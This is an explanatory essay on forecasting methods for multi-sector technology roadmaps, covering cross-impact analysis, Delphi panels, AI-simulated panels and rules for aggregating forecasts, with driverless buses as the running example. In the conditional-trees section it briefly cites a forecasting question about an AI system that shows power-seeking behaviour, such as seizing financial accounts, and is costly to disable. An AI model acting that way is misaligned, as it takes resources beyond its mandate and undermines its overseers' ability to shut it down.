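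Some maps never settle into a resting state. Adigun and colleagues created seven artificial experts by randomly altering the links in a 13-factor map of stroke risk. One expert's map had a single resting state, another cycled through three states, and a third had two resting states and a cycle of five states.

These maps suit a roadmap with many contributors partly because organisers can merge them by averaging the weights. If an expert has left out a concept, Adigun and colleagues fill in zeros for it. This allows the maps to be averaged, but it treats an omission as a judgement that there is no effect. With a mixed panel, it can easily weaken links that only one sector understands. For example, if an insurer gives the link from law to insurance a weight of 0.8 and two engineers never mention insurance, the average is 0.27.

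Adigun and colleagues then give more weight to experts whose maps produce results furthest from the group's, by analogy with the legal rule that relevant evidence has to make some fact more or less probable. In one trial, an expert who began with half the total weight ended up with 8% to 13%, depending on the starting state. This method could give the lone insurer more influence, though it would equally favour someone who was simply wrong.

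### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, contributors estimate how likely each event is on its own and how much each would raise or lower the chances of the others. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* notes that in some versions contributors also estimate conditional probabilities directly.

The Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology* describes the first computer version of cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward programmed in 1968 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each event's impact on another was scored from −10 to +10. The program picked an event at random, decided by chance whether it happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. It then picked another, until it had decided them all. The program repeated this whole process, called a "play", many times.

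In one play for the buses, the law might come up first, with a 70% chance of passing, and fail. This lowers the chance of insurance from 70% to 40%, and insurance fails too. The technology's chance is unaffected, and it succeeds. After several thousand plays, the analyst can count how often each event happened, or how often all three did. The analyst can also raise one event's starting probability and see which others become more likely. The best way to bring about an event may be to invest in a different one that raises its probability.

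People often supply probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, describe the requirements that a set of probabilities must meet. Suppose a contributor gives the law a probability of 70%, insurance 70%, and insurance given the law 50%. Cases with the law then account for only 35 percentage points of the insurance estimate. The other 35 would have to come from cases without the law, which have a probability of only 30%.

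Jackson and Lawton also give bounds on the chance that several events all happen, which could replace the random plays. For three events at 70% each, the chance of all three must be between 10% and 70%. It is 10% if no two events ever fail together, because the three 30% chances of failure then add up to 90%. The 34% that comes from treating the events as independent is therefore not the lowest figure these estimates allow.

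A newer version, cross-impact balance, uses states instead of events. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, applied it to Germany's energy transition. Contributors choose a set of factors, define a few possible states for each, and score from −3 to +3 how strongly each state of one factor supports each state of another. To find the support for one state $l$ of factor $j$, the analyst adds up the scores from all the other factors:

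$$S_j(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}(l)$$

where $c_{ij}(l)$ is the score for the effect of factor $i$, in its present state, on state $l$. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support, or ties for it.

One possible future combines a permissive law, a bad crash record and cheap insurance. The law contributes +1 to the score for cheap insurance and −1 to the score for expensive insurance, while the crash record contributes −3 and +3. Cheap insurance therefore scores −2 and expensive insurance +2, so this future is inconsistent because it includes the lower-scoring option. A roadmap could contain this combination if the insurance and safety groups never compared their work.

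### Simulating dates through a graph

The most direct way to compute a date for the service is to simulate the graph many times. Contributors supply a range of dates for each milestone with no prerequisites, a range of delays for each of the others, and the type of every link. In each run, the computer draws dates and delays at random from these ranges. When a milestone has several prerequisites, the computer uses the latest of their dates if all are required and the earliest if any one is enough.

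Suppose the vehicle and the law could each arrive at any time from the start of 2026 to the start of 2034, as before, but insurers need the law first and then take up to two years. Three runs might look like this:

| Run | Vehicle | Law | Insurers' delay | Insurance | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2029 | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2 | 2033 | 2027 | 2 years | 2029 | 2033 |
| 3 | 2028 | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 2029 |

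Over many runs, the median date for the service is early 2032, and insurance arrives last in about 61% of runs. The 61% figure may be more useful than the median, because contributors can use it to see where an effort to save time is most likely to help. To add a common cause, the analyst can first draw whether a serious crash happens and, if it does, use later dates for everything it affects.

Ross and Ross simulate pathways in a similar way, though their output is the state of each factor every five years from 2025 to 2050. Their 15 factors have three states each, which makes over 14 million combinations. Every score has a confidence level, and for each run the computer draws a new value around the score, varying it more where confidence is low. This variation is 50% larger by 2050. The computer also adds random shocks to test whether a pathway holds up.

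A single language model played all five experts on the panel, which had no human members. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context, and the model was instructed to have them argue and not agree too quickly. The transcripts exceed 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how the panel reached a score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. Because one model played all five experts, though, they may well share its biases. The simulation shows how uncertain scores affect the result, but it would not reveal that the scores all leaned the same way.

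### Conditional forecasting questions

Some forecasters skip the full graph and ask how an early event would change the forecast of a later one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute developed from this approach. A conditional tree is a simple diagram of events leading to one final outcome, labelled with how much each event would change that outcome's probability. The final outcome in the paper is human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

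The research team interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees learned the basics in around ten minutes. Each gave a probability for the outcome, named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability considerably, and estimated what it would become if each event happened. The team turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI system that has shown power-seeking behaviour, such as taking control of financial accounts.

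Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view. In a simplified version for the buses, a forecaster thinks the service is 40% likely. A law has a 50% chance of passing in 2028. The forecast would rise to 60% if it passed and fall to 20% if it failed, so the expected change is 20 percentage points. A good benchmark score is 95% likely, and the forecast would rise to 41% with it and fall to 21% without it. The expected change is only 1.9 points because the forecaster is already nearly sure of the answer.

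McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were rated more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, but the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The ratings measure how much people expect to learn, and it will only start to become clear in 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted.

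The links in a conditional tree do not have to be causal. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems first caused a serious loss of people's rights or access to services in some country. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented the results on a forum, a reader found this surprising, since such an event might warn governments and lead them to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that in a related study a similar group thought escalating, deadly warning events would lower the risk.

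Both views can make sense, because an event can be evidence of danger and also lead people to reduce it. But anyone who plans from a conditional forecast needs to know whether the condition would help cause the outcome or is only evidence that it is likely. For example, driverless buses may be much more likely in cities where insurers offer cheap cover, but only because both follow from a good safety record. A minister who subsidised the insurance would then get fewer buses than the conditional probabilities implied.

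Conditional questions are also an easy way to find out why people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's chain of events and assigning your own probabilities to it. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI found questions about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) most informative, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Resolving one group's uncertainties would often not have persuaded the other. A roadmap group could compare which questions each of its sectors finds most informative before debating a date.

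### When a long chain gives too low a total

Leaving out required milestones makes a roadmap's date too early. Adding too many can make the outcome look almost impossible, and the best-known example in AI is an estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Their outcome is AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They list ten steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones succeed:

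| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
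| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

In a comment, one reader called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things at once. Unusually good algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive chips. The reader compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Requiring all five to be above average gives a chance of 1 in 32, but the true chance is one half, because a high value can offset a low one. The reader also expected AI to become transformative well before it learned as quickly as people do, in which case the second step is not required.

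Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they have already allowed for common causes. They agree that AI progress, running costs and chip production are "massively correlated", and say their 46% figure for chip production would be much lower if it did not assume success in the earlier steps. They chose steps that do not depend on any particular algorithm. They also stress that the outcome is demanding because it excludes AI that is brilliant but expensive, or cheap but uneven.

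Their multiplication is correct, because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, provided they raised the later probabilities enough. That is difficult, because one has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened and judge what else would be true there. Small errors also compound. The ten probabilities have the same product as ten steps of about 58% each. If each step were really 68%, the product would be about 2%, five times as high.

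The defence is weaker against alternative routes. In the same exchange, one of the two agreed that an AI system might first become excellent at AI research and use that to master other tasks, and was open to a higher figure for the second step. Dropping that step alone raises the total to about 1%. The estimate also dates from 2023, and there is now good reason to use higher figures for the software steps. Even with those changes the total would stay fairly low, so the argument depends mostly on the 16% for running costs, which the reader considered the least convincing number.

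This problem is especially likely in a roadmap with many sectors, because each sector may add its own condition and mark it as required. A union might list an agreement on drivers' jobs, and a city council might list a public consultation. If a service could start without the agreement, but more slowly, the people drawing the graph should mark the arrow "speeds up". They should ask the union and the operator separately before they decide.

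## How contributions from many organisations are gathered and combined

Organisers can compare a union's view of a dependency with an operator's only if they invite both. Deciding whom to invite is the first of several choices that can change the dates on a roadmap, and the people who make them often do not intend to influence the forecast.

### Choosing the sectors and the people

Whoever pays for a roadmap usually sets its scope and appoints a convener, who draws up the list of participants. In a company, the managers who commission a roadmap often use it themselves. O’Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston (2021) point out in *Agile Roadmapping* that governments often commission roadmaps for other public bodies to use, so the sponsor and the user may want different questions answered. For example, a ministry that hopes to attract investment might ask what it would take to have driverless buses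 by 2032, a question that will mostly attract participants who want the buses, while a city treasurer wants to know whether there will be any.

A sensible way to choose sectors is to identify who decides each milestone. For the buses, that would include legislators, the licensing authority, insurers, operators, city councils and the drivers' union. Passengers matter too, but they rarely have an organisation with staff to send.

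Nobody has a full list of milestones at this stage. O'Sullivan and colleagues quote an earlier description of the process as "somewhat paradoxical", because organisers need the right experts to make a roadmap but only find out who they are by making it. Their answer is to make a rough version in a day or two, identify who was missing, and invite those people to the next round.

The convener also has to pick people within each sector. An open call, like the one for the first US robotics roadmap, favours people who follow such calls and have time to write a proposal, while choosing people directly favours those the convener already knows. A large developer can send someone whose whole job is public policy, but a small bus company may have to take a manager away from running buses. The convener can pay people for their time and record who declined as well as who came.

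### Collecting private answers

When people first give their forecast dates in a meeting, the most senior or confident speaker can sway the others. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting answers privately. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) describes a variant for policy questions in which a steering committee picks the panel, runs at least two rounds and decides what feedback the panel sees.

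Suppose five experts forecast the first city with a driverless bus service:

| | Forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2029, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2041 | 2032 |
| Round 2, with reasons | 2031, 2034, 2034, 2036, 2040 | 2034 |
| Round 2, with only the median | 2031, 2032, 2032, 2033, 2036 | 2032 |

In the second row, the organisers passed on an anonymous comment from the person who said 2041, who argued that insurers will want several years of claims data before they cover a bus with no staff. The others had not thought of this and moved their dates later. In the third row, the organisers showed only the median, and people moved towards it. The experts in the third row agree more closely than those in the second, but they learned only what the others thought. Agreement at the end of a Delphi is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and the result depends heavily on how the organisers summarise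 the reasons.

Delphi is also slow. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and the people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a Delphi to produce a research agenda, and reported enough about their panel to show how selection works in practice. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or foresight exercises on AI. Fifteen answered the first questionnaire:

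| Sector | Invited | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 12 | 5 |
| Industry | 8 | 4 |
| Nonprofits | 10 | 4 |
| Government | 2 | 2 |

Academics were the largest group on the invitation list but made up only a third of the panel. All 17 people who did not answer had published on the topic, compared with ten of the 15 who did. The other five had helped to develop forecasting platforms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection probably affected the results, though they doubt that it changed the broad trends.

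The questionnaire asked whether forecasting AI progress could be a well-defined research topic, which questions and methods researchers should prioritise, and what they were neglecting. The facilitators merged the answers into a list and invited anonymous comments in a shared document, but received only two minor ones. Twelve of the 15 participants then scored about 40 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and could skip any item.

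The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance (4.62), followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision makers (4.54). Another question, how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be, scored 4.1 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest of any question. This suggests that it would be hard to find out how much to trust a 15-year roadmap.

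Among the methods, combinations of statistics and judgement scored highest for importance, at 4.52. Delphi scored 3.69, close to the average of 3.64. Prediction markets (3.18) and forecasting tournaments (2.99) scored lower, even though the panel included platform developers.

These rankings are rough. Only eight people scored the top question, and given the spread in their answers, chance alone could easily move its average by a quarter of a point. Two of the methods above got scores from only six or seven people. The panel also scored everything only once, so nobody could revise a score after seeing the group's, as a standard Delphi allows. The study is a good example of how to collect ideas from several sectors, but it produced no dates, so it doesn't test whether a mixed panel forecasts well.

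Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn that badly run surveys may tire out the few AI experts there are. They suggest that researchers practise on PhD students first, using questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, so that they can compare the results.

Forecasting platforms are another way to collect private answers. Anyone can register, give probabilities and update them at any time, and the platform scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. Some platforms let people assign probabilities across a range of dates, which suits a roadmap better than a single year. Scoring gives people a reason to be honest, although a score that arrives in 2035 is a fairly weak incentive today. The main drawback is self-selection. People who enjoy forecasting will take part, but an insurance underwriter who knows why cover will take four years probably won't. A roadmap's organisers can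 reduce this problem by running a closed round on a platform, inviting people from each sector and recording which sector each forecast came from.

### Panels that include AI systems

The cost of a Delphi has led several groups to try language models as facilitators or panel members. Some start from the real-time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. Contributors log in when they like, see the group's current answers and revise their own. Calleo and Pilla's *Real-Time AI Delphi* (2025) combines this format with AI for foresight and decision-making. *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi* (Calleo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) adds generative AI to a version that uses maps. Experts could, for example, mark the districts where they expect driverless buses first.

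The most cautious designs leave the judgements to people. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), a panel of six senior experts gives answers and reasons, and an AI system helps summarise them. This saves work, but the AI can leave out an awkward reason, just as a human facilitator can.

Other researchers have replaced the human panel with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A script assigns them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, and repeats the rounds until they agree. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses a similar method to forecast how generative AI will develop.

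Fifty roles played by one model probably do not amount to 50 opinions. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models reviewed one another's forecasts and then updated their own. This reduced the error score by about 4% in one set-up with different models, but groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. Newer models may forecast much better than the old ones in these studies, but the roles would still share one model's biases, as in Ross and Ross's simulated panel.

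A simulated insurer also cannot report what a real insurer has decided but not published. *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, which included an AI "clone" of a human expert, concludes that AI can add perspectives to a panel but cannot replace individual experts. According to the overview in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, another experiment found that panels of people and language models reach agreement faster. Faster agreement is not always good for a roadmap, since it may just mean that people accepted the model's wording. AI panelists are probably most useful before the real panel meets, to find vague milestones and missing conditions with little effort.

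### Workshops around a chart

Private answers show that people disagree, and a workshop is a chance to find out why. O’Sullivan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which the UK roadmap for self-driving vehicles also relied on in part:

1. The facilitators put up a large chart, on paper or on a screen, with time running across it and a row for each layer.
2. Participants write events, barriers and opportunities on sticky notes and place them on the chart. They draw arrows between notes that depend on one another.
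3. The facilitators group similar notes and remove duplicates.
4. Participants vote by putting coloured dots next to the notes they think matter most.
5. Small groups study the winning notes in detail, and the facilitators add what they find to the main chart.

Attendance affects the vote. If 12 developers and eight other people each have three dots, the developers hold 36 of the 60. The dots also measure importance, which people can easily confuse with likelihood. A note may collect many dots because participants badly want the event to happen, and then appear prominently on the chart at whatever date its writer chose. Organisers can ask participants to date the winning notes privately, before and after the discussion, and keep both sets of dates.

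O’Sullivan and colleagues call their own approach agile roadmapping. They use the half-finished chart to decide what evidence to collect next and whom to invite. Participants use a different colour for each stakeholder group, and they can mark how confident they are and how much they know about the subject. The facilitators then look for patterns. With the driverless buses, these might be:

| Pattern on the chart | What it may mean | What to do next |
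|---|---|---|
| The insurance row is empty after 2028 | Nobody in the room knows about insurance | Invite insurers |
| Only developers put notes around remote supervision | They know something the others don't, or the others think it matters less | Ask the other groups about it |
| Participants are confident about the new law but have little expertise | The date is a guess | Ask a legislative specialist |
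| Arrows connect one note, the safety approval, to many others | It may be a bottleneck | Bring in people from each connected area |
| An arrow runs straight from a laboratory result to a city service | Several steps are missing | Map the steps in between |

If the organisers cannot afford to follow up every pattern, they can ask the sponsor for more money or cover fewer topics in greater depth. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest stopping when further detail no longer changes the main events and pathways, or when it exceeds what the users need.

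The method can reveal a missing group only if the chart has a row for it. If the organisers never drew a row for labour relations, the chart won't show that the drivers' union is missing. It would help to ask participants, before they start, which rows they would add. O'Sullivan and colleagues present their principles as preliminary and call for tests. Their method is a plausible way to find missing evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it makes the dates on the charts more accurate.

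### What rivals are willing and allowed to share

The launch date a developer gives in public is often an ambition. Suppose a company has told investors that it will have buses in service in 2029, while its engineers expect 2032. Its representative can hardly say 2032 in front of competitors and officials, so he or she gives the workshop the 2029 date. A regulator may also be guarded because it does not want to seem to promise an approval, and a union in pay talks may not want to suggest that its members are easy to replace.

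Anonymity can make contributors a little more candid, though in a small industry people can often guess who wrote what. Changing the question may help more. Instead of asking "When will your company launch?", which requires a confidential answer, organisers can ask "When will any company first run this service in ten cities?" Contributors can then use what they know without revealing their own plans. Organisers can also ask separately for each company's public target and enter it on the chart as a goal.

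Competition law limits what companies can share, even when they want to be frank. The details differ between countries, but competitors generally may not coordinate prices, output or the timing of new products, and sharing confidential plans can be illegal even without a formal agreement.

Competition law also applies to technical meetings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it revealed the cartel. The companies had used regular technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and how far a car could drive between refills, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and joint work on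 software for dosing the fluid.

By analogy, rival bus developers could probably discuss a common test method, a shared need for better sensors, or a standard way for the police to stop a driverless bus. They should not tell one another which cities they will enter in 2030 or agree not to launch before then. Published information is usually safe to discuss, and old or combined figures are usually safer than current figures from individual companies. Lawyers often check the agenda beforehand and sit in on the meeting.

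For sensitive dates, the organisers can appoint a neutral third party to collect the answers and publish only a combined figure. This hides individual answers only if there are enough contributors. If two companies take part and the published average is 2030, the one that said 2028 can work out that its rival said 2032, which it could not do with ten companies. A combined figure about future launches can still cause legal trouble if it helps companies to slow down together, so the organisers need legal advice before they ask for dates.

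### Turning many answers into one

Aggregation combines many forecasts into one, and different rules for doing this can give different results. Suppose three people put the chance of driverless buses in ten cities by 2032 at 2%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 24% and the median is 20%.

A third option is to average in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three forecasts are odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of three odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the cube root:

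$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{1}} \approx \frac{1}{5.8}$$

Odds of 1 to 5.8 are a probability of about 15%. This is lower than the plain average because the step from 20% to 2% is much larger in log-odds than the step from 20% to 50%. The lower figure makes sense if the person who said 2% has a good reason to be so sure, such as knowing that the law will not change in time.

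It also gives a lot of power to anyone who states an extreme view. If that person said 0.2% instead, the plain average would fall only to 23%, but the log-odds average would halve to 7%. If they said 0%, the log-odds average would be zero whatever the others said. The median would remain 20% in all these cases. Averaging log-odds therefore suits forecasters with no stake in the result better than it suits lobbyists.

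With dates, much depends on whether the organisers count people or sectors. Suppose 60 developers say 2027 and 40 people from other sectors say 2035:

| Rule | Combined date |
|---|---|
| Median of all 100 people | 2027 |
| Average of all 100 people | 2030 |
| Average of the two groups, counted equally | 2031 |
| Average of the two groups, weighted by past accuracy | 2034 |

The median protects against exaggeration. In a panel of ten, one person who names a date 20 years later than they really expect moves the average two years later but has little or no effect on the median. Here, though, the dates given by the 40 people in the minority have no effect on the median. The median is also unstable when a panel has two camps. If 21 of the developers had missed the meeting, it would have moved from 2027 to 2035.

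Counting the groups equally stops a sector from gaining influence by sending more people, but someone has to decide what counts as a group. If the organisers split the 40 others into regulators and insurers, who all still say 2035, three equal groups give an average of 2032. A sponsor who wanted a later date could keep splitting them. It is safest to fix the groups and the rule before anyone sees the answers.

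The weights in the last row of the table depend on a track record. The example assumes that the developers' past dates had a typical error of six years and the other sectors' dates an error of two years. A common rule weights each group in proportion to one divided by the square of its error, which gives the developers 10% and the others 90%. If the developers' dates had nearly always been six years too early, it might be better to correct the bias directly by changing their forecast of 2027 to 2033.

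Few roadmap contributors have a long record of forecasts, and many of the dates they have given are still in the future. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, credit the mathematician Roger Cooke with a method of weighting experts by performance. The organisers ask each expert test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to experts whose stated ranges are both reliable and narrow. For the buses, a test question might be how long the last five approvals of new vehicle types took. The method works well only if people who do well on such questions also do well on dates 15 years away, which is hard to check.

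Sometimes it is best not to combine the answers. None of the 100 people in the example expects the buses in 2030 or 2031, so either date would imply a consensus that does not exist. The roadmap could instead print the two dates people did give and explain the gap. The explanation might be that the developers expect insurers to accept test data, while the insurers say they will wait for claims data. Readers can then watch what the insurers do. Printing both dates also gives the minority a reason to stay involved, much as Motorola's minority report did. Readers who must set a budget still need a single date, so the organisers could add one and name the rule that produced it.

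### Drafting, review and revision

After a one-off workshop, the convener's staff or a consultant often turns the notes and numbers into a document. Other roadmaps, such as the semiconductor industry's, use standing working groups, committees that each look after one part of the roadmap from edition to edition. Members' organisations usually pay for their time, and a chair or a few volunteers write the text between meetings. A standing group remembers why it chose a date and can learn from forecasts that turned out wrong. But established firms can come to dominate it, because a new company may not have existed when the group formed and may not have staff to spare.

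The person who drafts the roadmap has considerable influence over how its forecasts are presented. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a service will be available by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2037. The drafter could defensibly summarise this as "by 2031", "in the 2030s" or "probably by 2037", and a sponsor with the right to approve the text may prefer "by 2031". The organisers can limit such influence by publishing the panel's numbers next to the prose and recording who changed each date after the panel finished.

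Outside reviewers can catch errors that the whole group shares, provided they are not too similar to the group. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, revised a set of AI scenarios over some months through several rounds of feedback. Some of the informal feedback came from other AI scenario projects and from a study group of civil society researchers who criticised one another's work. Such reviewers know the subject well, but many of them probably read the same papers as CFG and share its assumptions. For the bus roadmap, a useful reviewer might be someone who has tried to introduce a new tram line and knows how long city councils take to make decisions.

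Readers of a roadmap need to know who paid for it, who took part, who declined and how the organisers combined the answers, but they seldom get much of this information. O'Sullivan and colleagues find that roadmaps for science and innovation policy rarely include any statement about the limits of their data or analysis.

Revising a roadmap adds another source of error, because the panel changes as well as the evidence. Suppose ten developers say 2028 and ten insurers say 2034 in the first edition, for an average of 2031. If five insurers don't return for the second edition, the average becomes 2030 even if nobody changes their mind. The organisers can avoid this by giving each sector equal weight in both editions, or by also reporting the change among people who answered both times. They should keep the old editions online, because otherwise nobody can measure how far the forecast dates have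 slipped.

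## The argument that input from several sectors reduces bias

People who invite insurers, unions and city councils to help date a driverless bus service often hope that everyone's mistakes will cancel out. Cremer and Whittlestone give this as a reason to consult non-experts about new technology: a greater diversity of views leads to a "cancellation of errors". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

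1. Sectors hold different information and have different interests.
2. Their errors therefore lean in different directions.
3. Contributors report what they believe.
4. Discussion does not make them all err alike.
5. The rule for combining the forecasts lets the errors offset each other.

If all five are true, the combined date should be less biased than the date a typical sector would give on its own. Averaging has this effect only if some sectors' dates are too early and others' are too late.

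### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose $n$ contributors forecast the dates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with mean $\bar{x}$, and the event comes at $t$. Each contributor's error has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the group's mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

$$x_i - t = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - t)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(x_i - t)^2 = (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + 2(x_i - \bar{x})(\bar{x} - t) + (\bar{x} - t)^2$$

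Now average this over all the contributors. The middle term disappears, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues call this the diversity prediction theorem in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), and use the variance to measure a group's diversity.

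Take five contributors who forecast 2026, 2027, 2031, 2034 and 2037. Their mean is 2031 and the variance is 17.2. The table shows how they do if the event comes in 2030 and if it comes in 2023:

| Event comes in | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Mean is out by | Best contributor is out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2023 | 81.2 | 17.2 | 64 | 8 years | 3 years |

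Suppose five contributors forecast the year of an event, and their mean forecast is 2031. If the event comes in 2030, two forecasts are too early and three are too late, so the errors partly offset. The contributors miss by 3.8 years on average, but their mean misses by only one. If the event comes in 2023, all five forecasts are too late, and the mean misses by eight years, as much as the contributors do on average. Nobody could tell these cases apart before the event, since the forecasts are identical. The argument therefore needs errors on both sides of the truth, and disagreement among contributors doesn't guarantee that.

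More diversity can come with more error, because a contributor who adds diversity usually also changes the other term in the formula, the average squared error. Suppose the event comes in 2030 and the person who said 2037 had said 2047 instead. The variance would rise from 17.2 to 57.2 and the average squared error from 18.2 to 66.2, so the mean would be three years out instead of one.

Averaging guarantees only that the squared error of the mean is no larger than the contributors' average squared error. This follows from the fact that a variance is never negative. A minister who has no idea which of the five to trust would do better on this measure, on average, by using the mean than by picking one at random. The guarantee doesn't help a minister who has good reason to trust the person who said 2026.

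### What the sectors know and want

An insurer knows what bus accidents cost, and a developer knows how often remote staff have to help a bus. Their interests also differ. Their forecasts probably differ as a result, and two studies have looked for such differences among experts on other technologies.

Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) used two large Delphi surveys, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The Austrian survey, described in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technologie – Delphi – Austria*, had two rounds and covered 1,127 experts from science, business, public administration and user groups. They assessed nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations for the following 15 years, in seven fields including transport, medical technology and organic food.

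The experts in these surveys rated their own knowledge, and Tichy found that those who rated it higher were more optimistic. Among those with the top self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than academics or officials, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was, and whether it could lead the market. Tichy attributes this to insiders being involved in the work and underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it.

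The optimism was also stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. That is a problem for deployment roadmaps because, once the bus works, much of what a driverless bus service still needs is organisational, such as depots, permits and remote-supervision centres. Tichy recommends a fair mixture of experts with different levels of knowledge and different affiliations.

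Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence*, pooled 16 surveys in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. The experts gave a best case, a most likely cost and a worst case (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty as the gap between the worst and best cases, divided by the most likely cost. For example, an expert who says 4, 8 and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour has a range of (12 − 4)/8 = 1. They used regressions to separate the effects on this range of the expert's sector and region, the survey method, and the public research funding that the question assumed.

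Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than private-sector experts did, so they were less sure of their estimates. Whether their best-case estimates were more optimistic than industry's depended on the technology. Academics were more optimistic about nuclear power and carbon capture, though the carbon capture result comes from only 18 observations. They were more pessimistic about biofuels, and the two sectors hardly differed on solar power. Government experts were also more optimistic than industry about nuclear power and more pessimistic about biofuels.

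So it isn't safe to assume that industry always leans towards optimism. Nemet and colleagues suggest that recent experience explains part of the pattern. Companies in Europe and the United States had built few nuclear plants but had installed a lot of solar power, which may have given industry and academia a similar sense of solar's costs. If this is right, the most optimistic sector on an AI roadmap could change as companies gain experience deploying AI.

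The survey method affected uncertainty more than the expert's sector did. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, even though the designers of the remote surveys had worked hard to reduce overconfidence. In one online survey on nuclear power, for example, the designers asked for the extremes before the middle value and told experts to imagine that the true cost lay outside their range.

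Wider ranges are probably an improvement, since experts tend to be overconfident. But these ranges widened because the best-case cost estimates were lower, while the worst-case estimates were no higher. The interviewers seem to have helped people think of technical possibilities more than obstacles. If a roadmap's contributors already tend to predict dates that are too early, interviews like these could extend their ranges to even earlier dates. The ranges may also have been wider because people who agree to an interview have broader views to begin with.

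Higher assumed research funding also lowered the best-case costs, but it did not make the experts more certain overall. Readers who expect less funding than a generous roadmap assumes should therefore probably expect later dates.

### Different opinions and opposite errors

These studies show that experts in different sectors can hold different opinions, but not which sector was more accurate. The energy experts were estimating costs in 2030, which nobody can check yet. The forecast periods for most of the Austrian innovations still had years left when Tichy wrote, so the case that business experts were too optimistic must rest largely on their being more optimistic than other people, who may have been too pessimistic.

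Even if the business experts were wrong, the academics may have been wrong in the same direction, but by less. Combining their forecasts would then give a more accurate date than the business forecasts alone, but a less accurate one than the academic forecasts alone.

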